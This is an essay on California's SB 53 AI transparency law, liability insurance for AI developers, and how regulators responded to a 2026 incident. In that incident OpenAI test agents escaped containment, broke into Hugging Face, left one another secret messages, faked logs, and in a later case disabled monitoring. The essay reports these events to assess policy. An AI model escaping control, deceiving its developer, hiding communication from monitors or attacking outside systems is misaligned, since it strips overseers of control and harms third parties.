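On November 6, 2025, less than six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Bengio (2025) called liability insurance "an option worth considering" on social media and wrote that it could make AI developers safer and more accountable through market pressure. He linked to a Financial Times article whose headline was blunter, "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". According to the subheading, Bengio was urging governments to require technology companies to cover catastrophic outcomes and fund safety research.

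Bengio also discussed disclosure in remarks to a London audience, which Hersey (2025) reported in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*. Bengio said governments should both require more transparency about how developers manage risk and give companies incentives to take the issues seriously. California had just passed a law that mostly did the first. His remarks suggest he did not think disclosure alone would give companies enough reason to be careful.

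As Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI, a nuclear reactor accident could cost far more than any operator owned. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get. Insurers would not bear such large losses alone, so they formed pools to share them.

Suppose a law required a frontier developer to carry $10 billion of insurance, as in the earlier example, and no insurer would risk more than $1 billion. Ten insurers could each take a tenth of the risk and premium, and together pay for one team of engineers to inspect the developer. The engineers would check whether the developer had taken the $20 million precaution, because the precaution would halve the insurers' expected loss.

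If the disaster cost $30 billion, the pool would pay only the first $10 billion. A law could make the other developers contribute to the rest, as American reactor operators must when another operator's accident exceeds its insurance. Each company would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Without such a law, the government would have to pay the remaining $20 billion, or the victims would bear those losses themselves.

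*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for losses too large and too closely connected for private insurers. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for in a year, but a single flaw in a popular AI model could produce claims from thousands of businesses on the same day.

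Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes compulsory insurance, capped strict liability, and a rule that liability be "exclusive". Only the developer would be liable to victims, so they would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. The rules would apply to events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have.

This would be tougher on developers than SB 1047 in that they would pay even if they had been careful, which the four professors had stressed was not true under that bill. But the limit on what they would pay makes it gentler. Exclusive liability also departs from the academics' 2024 letter, in which they wanted the people who use a model to answer for the risks they create. Bengio did not say in his post which of these rules he wanted, so his interest in nuclear-style insurance doesn't show that he had come to favor strict liability.

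### Would insurers make developers safer?

Bengio's idea depends on whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's website quotes two skeptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce their risks. The post argues the opposite, but acknowledges that insurers could end up protecting their customers through legal maneuvering rather than by spreading good practice.

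The skeptics' doubt is reasonable while data is scarce. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents before anything else, because insurers can't set a price without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are. Disclosure and insurance would therefore work better together. SB 53 might help a little, because insurers could read every large developer's published safety framework. The law's incident reports are confidential, so insurers would see only the state's anonymized yearly summary. An insurer could also ask for much more than SB 53 requires and refuse to cover a company that wouldn't answer.

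If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not legally release its model or, depending on the law, perhaps even train it. In their August 2024 letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had reassured readers that SB 1047 would not make companies seek permission from a government agency, but compulsory insurance would in effect make them seek it from an insurer. CSIS reports that insurers are already retreating from AI risk. If they refused all developers, the requirement would become a ban.

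This could make compulsory insurance stricter than SB 1047, which let developers judge first whether their own models were safe. Compulsory insurance would also need a liability rule to work. If victims couldn't win in court, insurers would pay out little, charge low premiums, and not bother to inspect the developer.

### Do the researchers' positions fit together?

Bengio supported the March version of SB 813 in April and suggested compulsory insurance in November, but the two would have worked against each other. A certified developer with a complete defense would have had almost nothing to insure, so its insurer would have had no reason to reward it for being more careful than the certificate required.

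Bengio may have seen both SB 813 and insurance as ways to have an outsider check the company. Under SB 813, a standards body would have done this and could have withdrawn the company's legal protection. With insurance, the insurer would do it and could raise the premium. SB 1047 would have used auditors and the attorney general. On this reading, Bengio cared most that an outsider would check the company and that the company would lose money if it failed, and lawsuits were one way to achieve this. A sensible policy could combine insurance and audits, for example by making insurers rely on independent auditors. CSIS recommends licensing such auditors as well as preparing the federal backstop.

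SB 53 fits this reading less well. It creates no outside inspector and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Bengio could still have supported it as a source of information for future auditors and insurers.

Another possibility is that he and the others supported any serious proposal that would add some safety and had a chance of passing. That would explain why they backed both a bill that weakened liability and one that left it alone. The April letter is consistent with this, since its signatories expected to disagree about what should come next. But if researchers sign any proposal that improves on the status quo, their signatures aren't evidence of which policy they like best.

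The evidence is clearest for Bengio, who was still interested in making developers pay for catastrophes after SB 53 became law. Hinton, Russell and Lessig signed the SB 813 letter with him, but his post about insurance isn't evidence of their views. Their signatures show that they were willing to accept less liability in return for outside certification, but not how much less, because the letter's vague phrase about legal protections fits both the weaker presumption and the complete defense.

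The signatures also don't represent everyone who defended liability in 2024. The law professors Peter Salib, Yonathan Arbel and Noam Kolt signed the academics' letter for SB 1047 but not the one for SB 813. They may have objected to the shield, or Fathom may never have asked them. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Any of these researchers' positions on it would be more direct evidence of their views on liability, because the bill is mainly about who can sue and for what, whereas SB 813 combined a liability rule with safety standards that they had other reasons to want.

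## How have the supporters' expectations held up since the laws passed?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the RAISE Act does not until January 1, 2027, so almost all the evidence comes from California. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Supporters had argued for incident reports so that governments would hear about dangerous failures like this one, but California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

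### Did developers publish better safety plans?

Supporters expected published frameworks to turn voluntary promises into duties and to show outsiders how companies managed risk. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anyone can look up whether a company has posted a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it.

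The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had predicted this problem in November 2025. It expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the law he had signed "does a little, not enough".

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raised similar doubts, finding that SB 53 only partly or vaguely met a set of principles for governing AI. The principles call for proof that a company can do what it promises, whereas SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". The analysis came out in January, so it assesses the law's wording, not the documents companies have published under it.

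Ten months later, California still had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), listed this decision among those that would shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If the state accepts general statements, a company can satisfy the law with much the same plan it would have published voluntarily.

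A useful comparison of each company's new framework with its old one would look for promises specific enough that an outsider could tell if the company broke them. More pages or headings would not show that the law had improved anything. A promise that a person will review every alert within an hour would be much more useful to the attorney general than a promise to monitor agents closely during tests, because "closely" could mean almost anything.

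### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report the breach?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, so a break-in at a company's servers would rarely qualify under them.

The fourth kind is harder to judge. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception to get around the developer's monitoring.

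The law exempts deception from the reporting duty only if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI was using to measure how well they could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local described the exemption more broadly, saying the duty was limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

It is harder to tell whether the breach showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that attack a company without being told to are an obvious concern. But OpenAI could reply that breaking into one company falls far short of killing more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The law does not specify how much greater the risk has to be.

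Snow gave his opinion about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. In September, a spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not address whether the deception made this incident reportable.

Even if the law had covered the breach, the state might have learned little from the report. A report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary of SB 53, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report would also have come late. OpenAI announced the breach on July 21, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*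 (2026). If it had discovered the breach that day, its 15 days to report would have ended on August 5, two weeks after the announcement.

Reports about earlier incidents would have been more valuable. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. If the state had heard about these events in May or June, then before the agents reached Hugging Face it could have asked OpenAI how it was containing them.

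A broader definition would not have been enough by itself, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company that doesn't monitor its agents can miss an incident and so never have to report it. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### How did the public find out?

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, and the state's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027, so the public had to rely on other sources. Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then said its own agents were responsible. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

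These findings are far more informative than the short statement SB 53 would have required. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They looked at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded to the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but said little about OpenAI's "organizational failures".

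The Working Group had asked for more openness about limits on outside evaluators, but SB 53 gives outsiders no right to examine an incident.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The October incident may fit SB 53's fourth kind of incident better than the Hugging Face breach does, because the agents were working inside the company. If OpenAI reported it to the state, the report would be confidential.

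The largest number of reported incidents came from a lawsuit. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* revealed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported to the attorney general, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial. Still, it took an investigation to get a number that legislators would want when estimating how often developers lose control of their models.

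OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Both could be right, because a company can publish a great deal about the incidents it chooses to discuss while withholding a full list.

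Other officials had no more success with informal requests. Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Would the stronger bills have covered the breach?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement, which would have applied to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including those in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have avoided reporting on the grounds that no one was injured.

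SB 1047 might not have prevented the breach. It barred the use of dangerous models but made an exception for training and evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI could have formally met the requirements for a safety protocol and shutdown mechanism and still failed to notice that its agents had escaped.

Calvin thought audits under SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents. The bill would have required audits starting in 2026, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Auditors, officials and companies would at least have started to work out what an audit should examine.

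New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would also have been broader than SB 53. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* noted that New York's version required reports of hacking that created only a potential for serious harm. The December rewrite replaced that rule with California's. If the same breach happened in 2027, OpenAI could make the same argument to New York for not reporting it, though the state's new office may be able to require such reports by regulation.

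### Has California enforced SB 53?

As part of his investigation of the Hugging Face breach, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including while testing their models.

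Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

That last allegation is close to what SB 53 prohibits, since a large developer must comply with its published framework. But an internal policy may contain promises that the framework doesn't, so breaking the policy doesn't necessarily violate SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state might be able to use a violation of SB 53 to support its case. The choice of laws on the title page doesn't mean that Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53.

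The older laws let Bonta ask for more than SB 53's penalties. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named as defendants, or $5,000 per violation in total. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. If it instead counted each user misled by a false statement as one violation, 200 users would bring the total to $1 million. The court order is likely to matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $400,000 penalty.

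According to IBTimes UK, the state argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court weighing that argument would have to consider what precautions OpenAI should have taken, much as it would in a negligence case. SB 53 avoids that question, while SB 1047 would have provided a standard written for AI developers. Without that standard, the state has to apply a general law to a new kind of accident, and OpenAI has more room to argue that the law doesn't apply.

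OpenAI's spokesman said Bonta's lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Other labs have had similar failures. Anthropic, for example, said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But a court could still find that OpenAI was careless, even if the problem is common in the industry.

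The lawsuit partly confirms the Working Group's prediction that disclosure would leave companies with poor practices more exposed in court. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's public assurances about safety are also central to his claim that it misled people.

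OpenAI revealed more about the breach than SB 53 required, and the state then used some of that information in a lawsuit. This could lead other companies to publish less to reduce their legal risk. That is a good reason to make such disclosures compulsory, because companies could not then protect themselves by disclosing less than their competitors.

### Have employees used the new protections?

The attorney general's first yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports isn't due until 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way to tell how many employees have used SB 53's protections, because the bill exempts employees' reports from public records requests (bill text reproduced by FastDemocracy).

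San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* was pessimistic before the law took effect, because the final wording left out freelancers and thousands of staff outside critical safety roles. An engineer who ran the tests from which the agents escaped might qualify for protection, but a contractor who noticed strange network traffic would not.

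Many employees have spoken publicly instead. By September, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned over safety. In his complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. These statements show that employees are worried, but not that the law made it safer to speak, since people can sign a letter or resign without it.

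Bonta has asked anyone with information about the case to contact his office. If an OpenAI employee gave him evidence, the lawsuit may eventually reveal whether SB 53 protected that person. SB 53's protections are most useful for detailed evidence that an employee can't put in an open letter, such as a record of alerts that managers ignored.

### Did transparency lead to stronger rules?

Other states have copied SB 53, and Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, by state representative Daniel Didech, is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028, two years before the audits that California's legislators cut from SB 53 would have started.

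The Illinois law supports the hope that a modest first law would make a stricter one easier to pass. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. But supporters also expected incident reports to supply the evidence for stricter rules, and Illinois acted before California had published its first summary of those reports. Illinois legislators could build on SB 53's text and knew that a governor had signed it, but they did not yet have data from it.

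California has moved more cautiously on audits. AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 in its final form leaves audits voluntary. A register can help a company find a qualified auditor but doesn't require it to hire one. The Illinois law could create demand for auditors, because the largest developers do business in both states. If Illinois accepted auditors from California's register, the two states together would have much of what SB 1047 offered on audits, about two years later than audits would have started under that bill.

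The Hugging Face breach also changed some politicians' and companies' positions. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 and its shutdown requirement, signed an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News. His spokeswoman told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had argued in 2025 for federal standards alone, asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from bypassing a developer's own security.

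This would address one of the main weaknesses the breach exposed, since a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. But the proposal is narrow and might not cover agents that took over a public website without reaching confidential information. The passages Engadget quotes also contain nothing about outside auditors or a duty of care, so OpenAI would still be checking its own work.

The push for these changes came from an incident that, according to the state, SB 53 did not cover. Kokotajlo and the Working Group had expected regular disclosure to inform later rules. Instead, a victim discovered an attack, the developer admitted responsibility, and politicians reacted to the publicity. Voluntary disclosure achieved much of what supporters had hoped the law would, but only after a failure too serious for the company to keep quiet.

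### Will Congress copy the state laws or override them?

Wiener said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs that governments agree on requiring developers to follow and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues hope California's experience will give Congress evidence about how such a law works.

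The breach strengthens ARI's case against using SB 53 as the federal standard. A federal law that copied its definition of an incident would extend California's reporting gap to the whole country. If that law also overrode state laws, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

As of September, the United States had no comprehensive AI law. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation. He blamed the breach on reinforcement learning, a method of training models through trial and reward, and proposed an AI Safety Institute with power over it. His proposal would regulate how companies build models, which is a stricter kind of rule than any in SB 53.

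On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord that promised "robust internal controls". His 2025 order against state AI laws still threatens SB 53. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and he joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to act.

### What do supporters now say about disclosure?

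The politicians who wrote the transparency laws are openly disappointed that the stronger bill failed. Wiener told Mission Local that opponents had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake. He compared the situation to national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens.

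In early September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the first three state laws on frontier AI, asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside parties to verify it. None of those laws imposed the limits they were asking companies to accept. They said the pact should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

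Ziosi and colleagues remain more positive about SB 53. They call it a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and want California to improve independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They say the law lets government bodies verify companies' claims. ARI's criticism is more accurate on this point, because officials can read what a company sends them but have no auditors to check it.

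The Carnegie report has close links to the law and to the companies the law regulates. Scott Singer, its lead writer, was also a lead writer of the Working Group's report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the Working Group, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works for OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which would benefit from staff who understand frontier models when it next has to decide whether deception by an agent is a reportable incident.

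Wiener and Bores are politicians and Calvin is a lawyer, so their regrets don't show that Hinton, Bengio or Russell came to the same view after the breach. Bengio had less reason to change his mind, because in 2025 he had already called for incentives as well as transparency.
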